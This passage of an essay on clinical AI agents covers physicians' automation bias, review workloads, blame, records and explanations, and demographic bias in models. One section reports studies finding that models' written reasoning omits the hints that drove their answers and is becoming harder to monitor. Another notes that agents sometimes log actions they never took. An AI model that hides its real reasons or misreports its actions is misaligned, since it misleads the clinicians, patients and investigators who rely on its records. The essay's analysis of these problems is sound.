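A reviewer has the power to refuse if refusing stops the action and brings the reviewer no penalty or extra work. A form that requires a written reason for rejecting but not for approving makes approving easier. Sánchez instead endorses a rule proposed by the medical ethicist Sokol, under which doctors who accept or reject a system's recommendation should be able to give a reason other than that the system made it, and should record that reason.

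### How well physicians catch bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025, is the most direct test of it in physicians. All 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations for half the participants and left the other half's unaltered.

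Physicians given the unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. Since half the cases in the second group came with sound advice, the loss on the other half was probably larger than the average loss.

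The training did not prevent the bias, but the trial cannot show that training is useless. Sánchez points out that every participant had received it, so nobody knows how much worse untrained physicians would have done. The participants also had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case and were free to ignore the AI, which makes careful checking far easier than it is in a queue of renewals.

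Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Because the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real screening software, and no patient depended on the readings, the experiment gives little idea of how often radiologists are misled at work.

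A reviewer may find it harder still to notice something the machine has left out, such as a blood test that an agent failed to ask for, because there is nothing to look at. Sánchez's review also includes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of errors, but it is still worrying for clinical agents because omissions were the larger problem in the benchmark studies that graded harm.

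Reviewers also reject or overlook good advice. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, so physicians cannot easily tell when the model is right. On a mammogram, by contrast, a radiologist can look at the spot the software has marked. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* suggests that medical students have similar difficulty judging a model's advice. Of the 185 students studied, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they knew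 it had changed their minds but apparently could not tell whether it had made them more accurate.

The same problems can arise when physicians review human work. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it came from an AI system or a human expert. A physician who signs off on a colleague's renewals may be misled as easily as one who signs off on an agent's.

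Better design can improve review. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because the two aids were not tested separately, it is unclear which one helped. The ratings were the average of three models from different families, so the light might well be green when all three make the same mistake.

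All these experiments concern diagnosis. A physician reviewing an agent's work often sees a finished order instead, which takes effect with a click. Physicians could catch errors in such orders more or less often than they catch errors in diagnoses.

### Two hundred renewals a day

There is a limit to what a hospital can expect of a reviewer. Suppose an agent prepares 200 prescription renewals a day and 2% of them, or four, are wrong. A physician who catches 70% of the errors misses 1.2 a day on average, so about 300 wrong renewals reach the pharmacy over 250 working days. At one minute per renewal, the checking takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day.

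The rates are assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change. Every row uses 200 renewals at one minute each.

| Renewals that are wrong | Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong per day | Caught per day | Let through per day | Review time per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 4 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 2% | 40% | 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2 hours 5 minutes |
| 0.2% | 70% | 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 11 hours 54 minutes |

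If the agent becomes ten times more accurate, as in the last row, patients are much safer but the reviewer's job is harder to justify. The physician spends nearly twelve hours reviewing renewals for each error caught. A manager will be tempted to shorten or abolish the checks, the same pressure Sparrow predicted for weapons. The physician may stop paying close attention even before that happens. A German nurse told Mache and colleagues, "The danger is that people stop questioning the system because it usually works."

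An average catch rate can also hide a type of error that the reviewer consistently misses. A reviewer who stops every wrong dose but never notices an old test result might still catch 70% of errors overall. The review would then give no protection to patients like the one in the potassium case.

A hospital could instead have software pick out the 20 riskiest renewals, such as those that combine two drugs affecting potassium, and have the physician spend the same 3 hours and 20 minutes on those, at ten minutes each. That is close to the time per case in the Pakistani trial. This would work only if the selection were good, since the other 180 renewals would go out unchecked. For a fault as simple as an old date, an automatic rule would be cheaper and more reliable than a person.

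The arithmetic also bears on the responsibility gap. Anyone who knows the two rates and the daily volume can estimate how many renewals will slip through, though not which ones. A manager who sets the volume and the time allowed therefore has the foresight and control that matter for blame. In the first section's example, a hospital allowed half an hour for two hundred renewals, or nine seconds each, which is barely enough time to open a chart.

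### When blame falls on the nearest person

After an accident, a reviewer may become what Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A summary by EPIC, an organisation of ethnographers, adds that blame can shift in this way unintentionally or deliberately. *Moral crumple zones*, a column in the *Observer*, gives as examples the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France airliner, and the safety driver of an Uber test car.

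In the Uber crash, a car driving itself with an operator on board ran over a pedestrian after its sensing system failed. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say the legal process relied on a narrow notion of control. In their broader view, control also belongs to the companies and regulators that decide how such a car is built and tested, and what its operator is expected to do.

Writers on medical AI make a similar point about the law, warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who tend to face the legal claims even when a developer's design or a hospital's staffing made the error likely. The doctor is easy to find, has a recognised duty to the patient and is named on the order. The engineers and managers are harder to identify and may have made their decisions years earlier. Developers and hospitals will also have less reason to fix the faults that only they can fix if the claims do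 fall on doctors.

So far this is more a prediction than a finding. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. Those referrals cannot show that doctors are taking the blame for others, because the Council has no power over software companies. Researchers have used mock juries to study how jurors would treat such a doctor.

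Clinicians seem to expect to remain responsible for what an agent does. Mache and colleagues interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany between November 2025 and February 2026. The interviewees thought that an agent might take over tasks but not the responsibility for them. "If something goes wrong, in the end it's still me who is responsible," one physician said. The physicians tended to talk about answering for bad outcomes, and the nurses about having to notice a mistake and step in. One nurse said patients would complain to the staff because they could hardly complain to the AI. Several interviewees also expected supervision to become a job in itself, and one nurse worried about never feeling finished while the system kept running in the background.

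These were volunteers talking mainly about systems they had not yet used. Their remarks are evidence of what clinicians expect, but do not establish what the law requires or what is fair. They suggest that many clinicians would not welcome a rule that simply released them from responsibility.

There are good reasons to resist such a rule. Imperfect review still protects patients. In the first row of the table, the physician stops 2.8 of four errors a day, and without a reviewer all four would get through. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, the tool gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and in 48 of them none of that advice reached the clinician's final notes. The clinicians may not have recognised the danger every time, but they did not simply copy what they were given. A reviewer who could never be blamed would also have one less reason to check the agent's work.

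The other reason is that a clinician's duty to a patient exists independently of the software. Giubilini argues in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that talk of responsibility gaps reveals something about health professionals' obligations that is true even without AI. A patient trusts a physician to look after them, and the physician cannot transfer that obligation to a program by letting it prepare the order.

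This duty is compatible with Elish's warning if we distinguish blame from answerability. The physician in the potassium case partly caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it, so on Kiener's account the physician owes the patient an explanation regardless of workload. How much blame the physician deserves depends on how much time the job allowed. With nine seconds for each renewal, the physician would be close to the person Elish describes, and most of the blame would belong to whoever set that pace. A physician who had time to open the chart but chose to approve the whole batch unread would deserve much more blame, though that would not excuse the developer or the hospital.

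## What records and explanations show after an error

In the potassium case, how much blame the physician deserves depends on facts that someone would have to recover afterwards, such as how long the renewal took and what the screen showed. People who call for "transparency" in medical AI may want any of four things, and a hospital can supply one without the others.

| Kind of transparency | The question it helps to answer | Who needs it most |
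|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of AI use | Did software play a part in this decision? | The patient or trainee |
| Published performance data | Was it reasonable to use this system for this purpose? | The hospital before it buys, and a regulator or court later |
| A trace, the stored record of an agent's inputs, steps, tool calls and outputs | What happened, and who could have stopped it? | Investigators, and the lawyers and insurers on each side |
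| An explanation of an output | Why did the agent reach this conclusion? | The clinician who must accept or reject it, and the patient later |

### Telling patients about AI

Patients who do not know that software prepared a prescription have no reason to ask for the software's records. The law requires that they be told only in some places and situations. The European Union's AI Act has required that people be told when they are dealing with a chatbot since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about patients' clinical information that clinics write to them with generative AI. These messages must include a notice that AI produced them and instructions for reaching a person, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed them. Texas requires practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis.

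Probably none of the three would cover the potassium case, because the agent never talked to the patient and made no diagnosis. An AI-written message about the renewal might need a notice in California if no clinician had read it, but the hospital would first have to recognise that clicking to approve a message is not the same as reading it. A label on the order itself would show whether AI contributed to it, whereas a general notice that the hospital "uses AI" would not help much.

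### Performance data and a US rule about to lapse

Since January 2025, a US federal rule has required companies that sell certified health-record software to give users 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply with it. These include who paid for the tool, which patients it suits, its known risks, its training data and how well it performs. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the definition of such a tool, which covers technology that learns from data and supports decisions with a prediction, classification or recommendation. Many clinical agents would fit that definition.

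The requirement to disclose source attributes will end on 28 December, together with developers' duty to manage the tools' risks, according to Nonalgorithmic's commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The change comes from a deregulatory rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), issued in October 2026 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification scheme. ONC had proposed removing 34 of the scheme's 60 criteria and removed only 14, but it still dropped the AI disclosures. It kept the basic privacy and security requirements, as Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

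ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some commenters pointed out that the disclosures were mainly read by hospitals' purchasing and safety teams. That objection seems right. A physician with nine seconds per renewal would not have studied a list of 31 attributes, but a committee choosing an agent might have, and a list of known limits could have prompted someone to ask about old test results. From late December, a hospital that wants this information will have to demand it in its contract. Nonalgorithmic adds that many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review, which leaves only the nondiscrimination rule to cover them at the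 federal level.

Even excellent performance data describe averages, so they cannot show what went wrong for one patient.

### What a trace of the potassium case must hold

*From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025) divides an agent into a model, the tools it calls, and a layer of software that plans the work and manages memory. A record of the model's text alone would miss failures in the tools and the software layer. To reconstruct the potassium case, investigators would need at least the following.

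| Item | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the model had changed since the hospital tested it |
| Prompt, including standing instructions and stored memory | Whether anybody had told the agent to check the age of results |
| Data read, with dates and sources | Whether the 14-month-old potassium result was the only one the agent had |
| Tool calls and the replies to them | Whether the agent searched for newer results, and what the record system returned |
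| Output | The exact order, and the summary the physician saw |
| Approver | Who approved the renewal, and whether in a batch |
| Time spent on review | Whether the physician opened the chart, and how long passed before the click |

The software around the agent should write this record. Agents sometimes note actions they never took, as the benchmark tests described earlier showed, so an agent's own notes do not prove what it did. Even a complete trace would lack the newer potassium result, and investigators would have to compare the trace with the outside laboratory's files to discover that the result was missing.

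Different organizations may also hold different parts of the record. The hospital would have the approval, the developer would have the agent's standing instructions, and the language model's supplier would have the details of the model version. If several agents share the work, each has its own steps to record. Matching these records months later could be difficult unless they all carry the same identifier for the run.

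A very short review time rules out a proper check. A long one is less informative, because a chart can stay open while the physician answers the telephone.

Records of review can also show how a system performs in use. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, is running a pilot in six states in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the pilot's records. In Texas, Nonalgorithmic reports, the AI approved 62% of requests, and 84% were approved after clinicians' review. If the reviewers overturned none of the AI's approvals, they approved about 58% of the requests that it had not. Calculating this figure requires records of both the AI's and the reviewers' decisions, but it is not an error rate, because the software may have passed doubtful cases to people by design.

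### Why running the agent again may not repeat the error

An investigator who gives the agent the same task again may get a different result, even if nobody has changed anything. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually chooses among the likely ones at random. Results can still vary with the random choice turned off, because computers round numbers as they add them. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference can change one word and then everything that follows it. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, 2025) reports that an open model gave 80 different answers when sent the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice turned off.

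The developer may also have replaced the model since the error, and the agent's memory may include later cases. In the potassium case, the patient's chart would now contain the high readings from the hospital stay. An agent reading it would probably refuse the renewal, and the developer could present that refusal as evidence that the agent works.

A good trace lets investigators restore the original inputs and run the agent many times. If an error occurs in 5% of runs and the runs are independent, there is a 36% chance that it won't appear in 20 runs (0.95²⁰). Investigators can also change one fact at a time. Suppose the agent renewed the drugs in 97 of 100 runs with the old potassium result, but in only 2 of 100 runs when the newer, high result was added. That would be strong evidence that the missing laboratory feed led to the renewal, and it would not depend on the agent's own explanation.

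### How long the records must last

The EU AI Act imposes the clearest duty to keep records. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider (roughly, the developer) and the deployer to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending regulation postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems in listed fields, including education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that marks students may therefore have to keep logs eight months before one that renews prescriptions. Cooley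 gives a date of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, which might affect some public hospitals.

Six months is a short time to keep evidence for an injury claim. In Germany, for example, a patient usually has three years to sue, counted from the end of the year in which they learned of the claim. A hospital must keep medical records for much longer than six months, but if it doesn't treat the trace as part of the record, it could lawfully delete the most important evidence before the patient has found a lawyer.

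The United States has no equivalent federal duty specific to AI agents, but federal security rules for health data require hospitals to have a way to record activity in systems that hold patients' records. Those logs can usually show who opened a chart and when, so they might well reveal that the physician approved the renewal without opening the chart. But they were designed to detect snooping, and they don't have to include the agent's prompt, the model's version or the reasoning behind an order. The source attributes would not have filled this gap, because they describe the product, not what it did in a particular case.

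### Whether an agent's stated reasons are its real ones

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a user can also ask for reasons afterwards. Neither text is a reliable record of what caused the output. A model computes each word inside its network, and its training favours text that is useful or leads to correct answers, whether or not that text describes the computation. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how a model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the standard school method.

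When a model's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer, the explanation can hide a bad reason. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models began to favour A on new questions, and justified it with arguments that almost never mentioned the pattern. In Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers added hints to questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time.

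Newer models have not solved the problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. Wang and colleagues found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that models' ability to reason without writing it down is closely correlated with improvements in pretraining, the first large stage of training. If that continues, a more capable clinical agent could make fewer errors but leave less evidence about those it makes.

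Hospitals may not receive a model's original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which catalogues the controls that AI companies offer their customers, found in May 2026 that OpenAI supplied summaries of the reasoning and that several Anthropic models omitted it by default. Having a model summarize the reasoning creates another chance to lose a detail, such as the date of a blood test.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that monitoring visible reasoning works only if five conditions all hold. For instance, even if the reasoning is informative, the person or program reading it may miss the harm. Such reasoning is still worth keeping, and AISI says other methods cannot yet fully replace it. An investigator who found "potassium normal, safe to renew" in the agent's reasoning would know to check the potassium result next. But even if that sentence accurately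 described how the agent decided, it would leave out how old the result was.

### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians reject more bad advice from AI when they can see the reasons for it. In the study, 457 US clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure, some with advice from an AI model. Some of that advice came with a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

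Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Sound advice from AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with the heat maps. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with the heat maps. That 2.3-point difference could easily be due to chance, so the heat maps gave little or no protection against bad advice, even though some of them highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis.

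A later experiment suggests that the form of the explanation matters mostly when the advice is right. Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *Care to Explain?*, showed 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice that supposedly came from an AI system. One kind of explanation marked the suspicious area, and the other showed a similar image from an earlier case. When the advice was correct, physicians who saw the marked area were right 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw the earlier case. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%. The experiment compared the explanations only with each other, so it cannot show whether either was better than none.

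Both experiments used images, and neither tested an agent's orders. A written explanation could work better, because a physician can check it against the chart, or worse, because a fluent argument for a wrong answer may be persuasive. The trial of accuracy ratings and coloured lights described earlier had a more encouraging result, but those aids told physicians how far to trust the advice and did not explain it. In the potassium case, the most useful addition to the screen would have been the date of the latest blood test, in large type next to the approval button. That date is evidence the physician could use even if the agent's stated reasoning were unreliable.

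### Blame, proof and trade secrets

A policy the American Medical Association adopted in June 2025 still calls for clinical AI tools to explain their outputs in a form that physicians can interpret and act on. It also calls for an independent body, such as a regulator or a medical society, to judge whether they do. The experiments support the policy's warning, reported by Hearing Review, against treating explanations as a substitute for other evidence of safety, such as randomised trials.

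In June 2026 the association went further on insurers, calling for rules that would make them give physicians and patients the clinical logic, sources and version history of any AI tool used to deny coverage, according to Henry's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. It also wants these tools audited at least once a year and after any material change. For autonomous clinical tools it asked for "transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy", which means performance data rather than a trace of each decision. None of these lobbying positions is binding.

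Explanations can expose physicians to blame. If the screen shows a reason for each recommendation, a developer or hospital can argue that the physician could have spotted the error but didn't. Similarly, US law already exempts some software from regulation as a medical device partly because clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. But the association's science council warns that without an explanation, clinicians may feel compelled to act on information whose accuracy they cannot assess.

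Both concerns are reasonable, but the experiments are a reason to be cautious about blaming the physician. If explanations seldom help physicians reject wrong advice, showing one gives the physician less control than it appears to. A court or hospital inquiry should ask whether the physician could have found the error from what was on the screen in the time allowed. An explanation that plainly stated the age of the blood test would count against the physician more than one that left it out.

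Injured patients' need to prove fault is a stronger argument for traces than for explanations, although it is offered in support of explanations. In the potassium case, the patient needs to show which data the agent read, what the developer had told it to check and what the physician did, and a trace would record all of this. An error of judgement is harder to prove. If an agent reads the right blood results and misinterprets them, as in the adrenal case described earlier, the trace shows the wrong conclusion but not necessarily the reason for it. An expert witness could still testify that the conclusion was wrong, and repeated runs could show how often the agent reaches it. The opposing side usually holds the trace, so EU law lets courts order disclosure and in some cases presume a defect.

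Developers may object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. The AMA council argues that intellectual property should not nullify a patient's right to transparency, and the 2025 policy gives it some protection but ranks it below explainability. Most of a trace raises little conflict, because details such as the date of a patient's blood test and the name of the approving physician are not trade secrets. The developer's standing instructions may be valuable, but a court can limit who sees them and how they are used. Raw reasoning is the most contested part, because competitors can use it to train their own models. It is also an unreliable guide to why an agent acted, so a patient who has the inputs, the tool calls and a preserved copy of the model to test may not need it.

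## How bias in training data passes into an agent's decisions

A trace can help explain one patient's injury, but some errors appear only when investigators compare groups of patients. If an agent refers fewer women than men with the same symptoms, each decision not to refer a woman may look defensible on its own. Bias here means that a system systematically treats groups of patients differently in ways their medical needs do not justify. It often begins in the training data.

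### From missing patients to a biased decision

A model learns least about the people missing from its data, and its average accuracy can hide the resulting errors. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites tests of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The software was wrong less than 1% of the time for lighter-skinned men and up to 34.7% of the time for darker-skinned women. The data can also include a patient but lack important results. In the potassium case, people who use the outside laboratory look healthier in the hospital's records than they are, because their abnormal results are stored elsewhere.

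The label, meaning the outcome that developers train a model to predict, may measure the wrong thing. A well-known example is an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) showed that the algorithm predicted healthcare costs as a stand-in for need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the algorithm gave Black patients lower scores. It did not use race as an input and predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy on costs would have revealed little sign of the bias. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

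Clinicians' prejudices can enter their notes. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reviews an experiment in which half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. In an emergency department study that the paper also reviews, 45% of women and 56% of men received an opioid despite similar pain scores. A model trained on such records is exposed to the weaker treatment but has no independent way to detect that the patient needed more.

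A language model learns which words and decisions tend to go together. If notes on women's chest pain mention anxiety more often than notes on men's, the model may favour anxiety as the explanation for a woman's pain. Further training by developers can weaken such associations, or only make them less visible when a user mentions race or sex directly.

An agent can act on a biased association from its training data in a way that affects its later decisions. If it orders no heart test for a woman with chest pain, her chart will show no abnormal result when the agent decides whether to admit her. The decision to send her home may then look sound to anyone who checks it against the record.

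### Changing only the patient's description

To test a model for bias, researchers give it a short case, called a vignette, and ask what to do. They then change only the patient's described group and ask again. One version might describe a man with chest pain and the other a woman with the same symptoms, blood pressure and test results. This is called a counterfactual test because it shows what the model would have done if the patient had belonged to another group. Researchers leave out cases, such as pregnancy, in which the patient's group justifies different care.

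Omar and colleagues (2025) tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half of them real, each presented with 32 different patient backgrounds. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations. They were more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, a summary from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution.

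The bias sometimes led the models to recommend more care. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, a review, reports that the models more often sent patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times more often for LGBTQIA+ subgroups, with no clinical reason. Unnecessary procedures and psychiatric referrals can also harm patients. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which tests models on children's emergency cases, therefore counts ratings that are too low separately from ratings that are too high.

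A changed answer is weak evidence of bias by itself, because models also change their answers when nothing in the case has changed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), six models changed 20.3% of their answers to medical exam questions when the researchers added a demographic description, but some of those answers might have changed without it.

*Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) works out how much of the change in a model's answers between patient groups comes from chance. Suppose a model orders a scan in 90% of runs when the patient is a man and 80% when the patient is a woman. Two runs of the man's case disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and two runs of the woman's case disagree 32% of the time. A run of the man's case and a run of the woman's disagree 26% of the time, only one point more than the 25% average of those two rates. In general, the extra disagreement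 is the square of the gap between the groups, so a ten-point gap in care (0.1) adds just one point (0.01). A test that only counts changed answers could easily miss that gap, and counting which group loses out is much more informative.

### Whether newer models do better

Newer models seem to show less bias in pain treatment, at least in short written cases. Researchers found that recommendations from GPT-2 and GPT-3, both released by 2020, differed by patients' race and gender. In November 2026, Young and Matthews reported results for 17 models in 24 configurations. Some versions of their cases stated the patient's race and sex, and others implied them with a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons showed a difference after they corrected for the number of comparisons, and every difference in rated pain was smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. The few differences that held up within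 a single model favoured Black patients.

The evidence on opioids is less precise. On six of the cases, the study could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points between groups in four of the models. The commercial models were also small or older versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems. The choice of model appeared to matter more than the patient's race. For white men with the same conditions, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%.

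The results for emergency triage are less favourable. In their *EQUITRIAGE* audit, Young and Matthews gave five models 9,346 pairs of cases, based on real visits to a Boston hospital, that differed in the patient's gender and first name. The models gave the two cases different urgency scores in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man, and Gemini-3-Flash did so 1.34 times as often. Two other models rated women and men as less urgent about equally often. Nemotron-3-Super, which changed its scores most often, slightly disadvantaged men.

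Young and Matthews suggest that developers' later training has removed the most direct form of racial bias in short tasks with plain descriptions. They also cite a triage audit in which homelessness, substance use and a psychiatric history led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. Other audits found that models recommended less aggressive treatment when a case contained stigmatising wording. Newer models may therefore be fairer when a patient's race is stated, but still reproduce the judgements in a clinician's notes.

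### Tests on agents that act

A 2026 test by Bellibatlu and colleagues comes closer to what an agent does. In it, a model triages a patient, orders tests, receives the results, decides on admission, prescribes and writes up the case. The researchers ran each of 16 invented cases ten times under identical conditions. The main model's actions differed in 8.7% of the pairs of runs they compared, ranging from 2.2% for intensive care to 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. These figures measure inconsistency. The researchers did not estimate bias, because they first wanted to establish how much variation an audit should expect from chance.

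*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,909 decisions by four models about hiring, lending and triage in which only the person's name varied. No difference in triage remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Four of the hiring tests did show a difference, with white men's names scoring lowest by about 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. The triage tests used only 12 sets of cases. Each decision was also a single response with no working tools, so the study cannot detect bias that builds up over several steps.

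An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* reported a substantial disparity because of a statistical mistake. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two runs. Even when only chance is at work, the gap between the highest and lowest of six numbers is on average about 2.25 times as large as the gap between two. A hospital that compares many groups could make the same mistake and blame an agent for bias it does not have.

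### How decisions create their own evidence

A biased system can also produce the data that seem to justify it. Suppose 10% of the people in each of two groups have a disease. A clinic refers a random half of the first group and a random quarter of the second for testing, and records the disease only in those people.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 1,000 |
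| Referred for testing | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Cases recorded | 500 | 250 |
| Rate in the records | 5% | 2.5% |
| Cases missed | 500 | 750 |

A model trained on these records will estimate that the second group is half as sick. If the clinic then divides its 7,500 referrals in proportion to the recorded rates, the groups again get 5,000 and 2,500, and the next set of records appears to confirm the model. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data used to train later models. A model that gives the apparently sicker group more than its proportional share widens the gap. If it divided the referrals four to one, the groups would get 6,000 and 1,500, and the recorded rates would become 6% and 1.5%.

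The mistake is to count untested people as healthy. Dividing the cases by the number of people tested gives the right rate, 10% in each group, but only because the clinic chose people at random. Suppose doctors had instead referred those who looked ill, and found 900 cases among the 5,000 people tested in the first group and 600 among the 2,500 in the second. The rates among those tested would be 18% and 24%, and the second group would wrongly look sicker.

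### Remedies and their costs

The most direct way to break the loop is a random audit, in which the clinic tests some people from each group regardless of what the model recommends. With 1,000 people from each group, the estimated rates would usually fall within two points of the true 10%, which is close enough to expose the false figures. However, about 900 of every 1,000 tests would find nothing, and some medical tests carry risks. Detecting small differences would also require many more tests. The clinic would need about 13,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a rate of 10% from one of 9%.

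Hospitals can instead check outcomes by group, using events they already record. This takes less work, but it can miss unfair treatment. DeepSeek-V3.1 tended to rate a patient as less urgent when the case described a woman, yet its triage scores corresponded to hospital admissions about equally well for men and women. Admission is a clinician's decision, so it may reflect the same bias as the scores. If groups differ in how often they fall ill, a hospital generally cannot satisfy every common definition of fairness at once, so someone has to choose among them.

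A better label addresses the cause of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues recommended predicting health instead of cost, for example by using the number of active chronic conditions. This requires more detailed data, and the records still leave out conditions nobody has tested for. Labels based on experts' opinions, such as ratings of surgical skill, can carry the experts' bias.

Hiding a patient's identity sometimes reduces bias with little loss of performance. When Young and Matthews removed the name, age and gender from triage cases, the share of Gemini-3-Flash's scores that changed fell from 11.7% to 0.5%, close to the share that changed on identical cases. Its agreement with human triage scores fell by only about 2%. But age often matters medically, as it does for a 71-year-old taking two drugs that raise potassium. When the researchers put age back, DeepSeek-V3.1 again rated women as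 less urgent more often than men, by a ratio of 1.25. Other details in a chart can also reveal a patient's group.

Changing the instructions takes even fewer resources, and *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, found some promising results. But the effects are hard to predict. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made all five models in *EQUITRIAGE* agree less with human triage scores and made four of them more sensitive to gender. A hospital therefore has to test any change to the instructions before relying on it.

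### Bias that no single patient can prove

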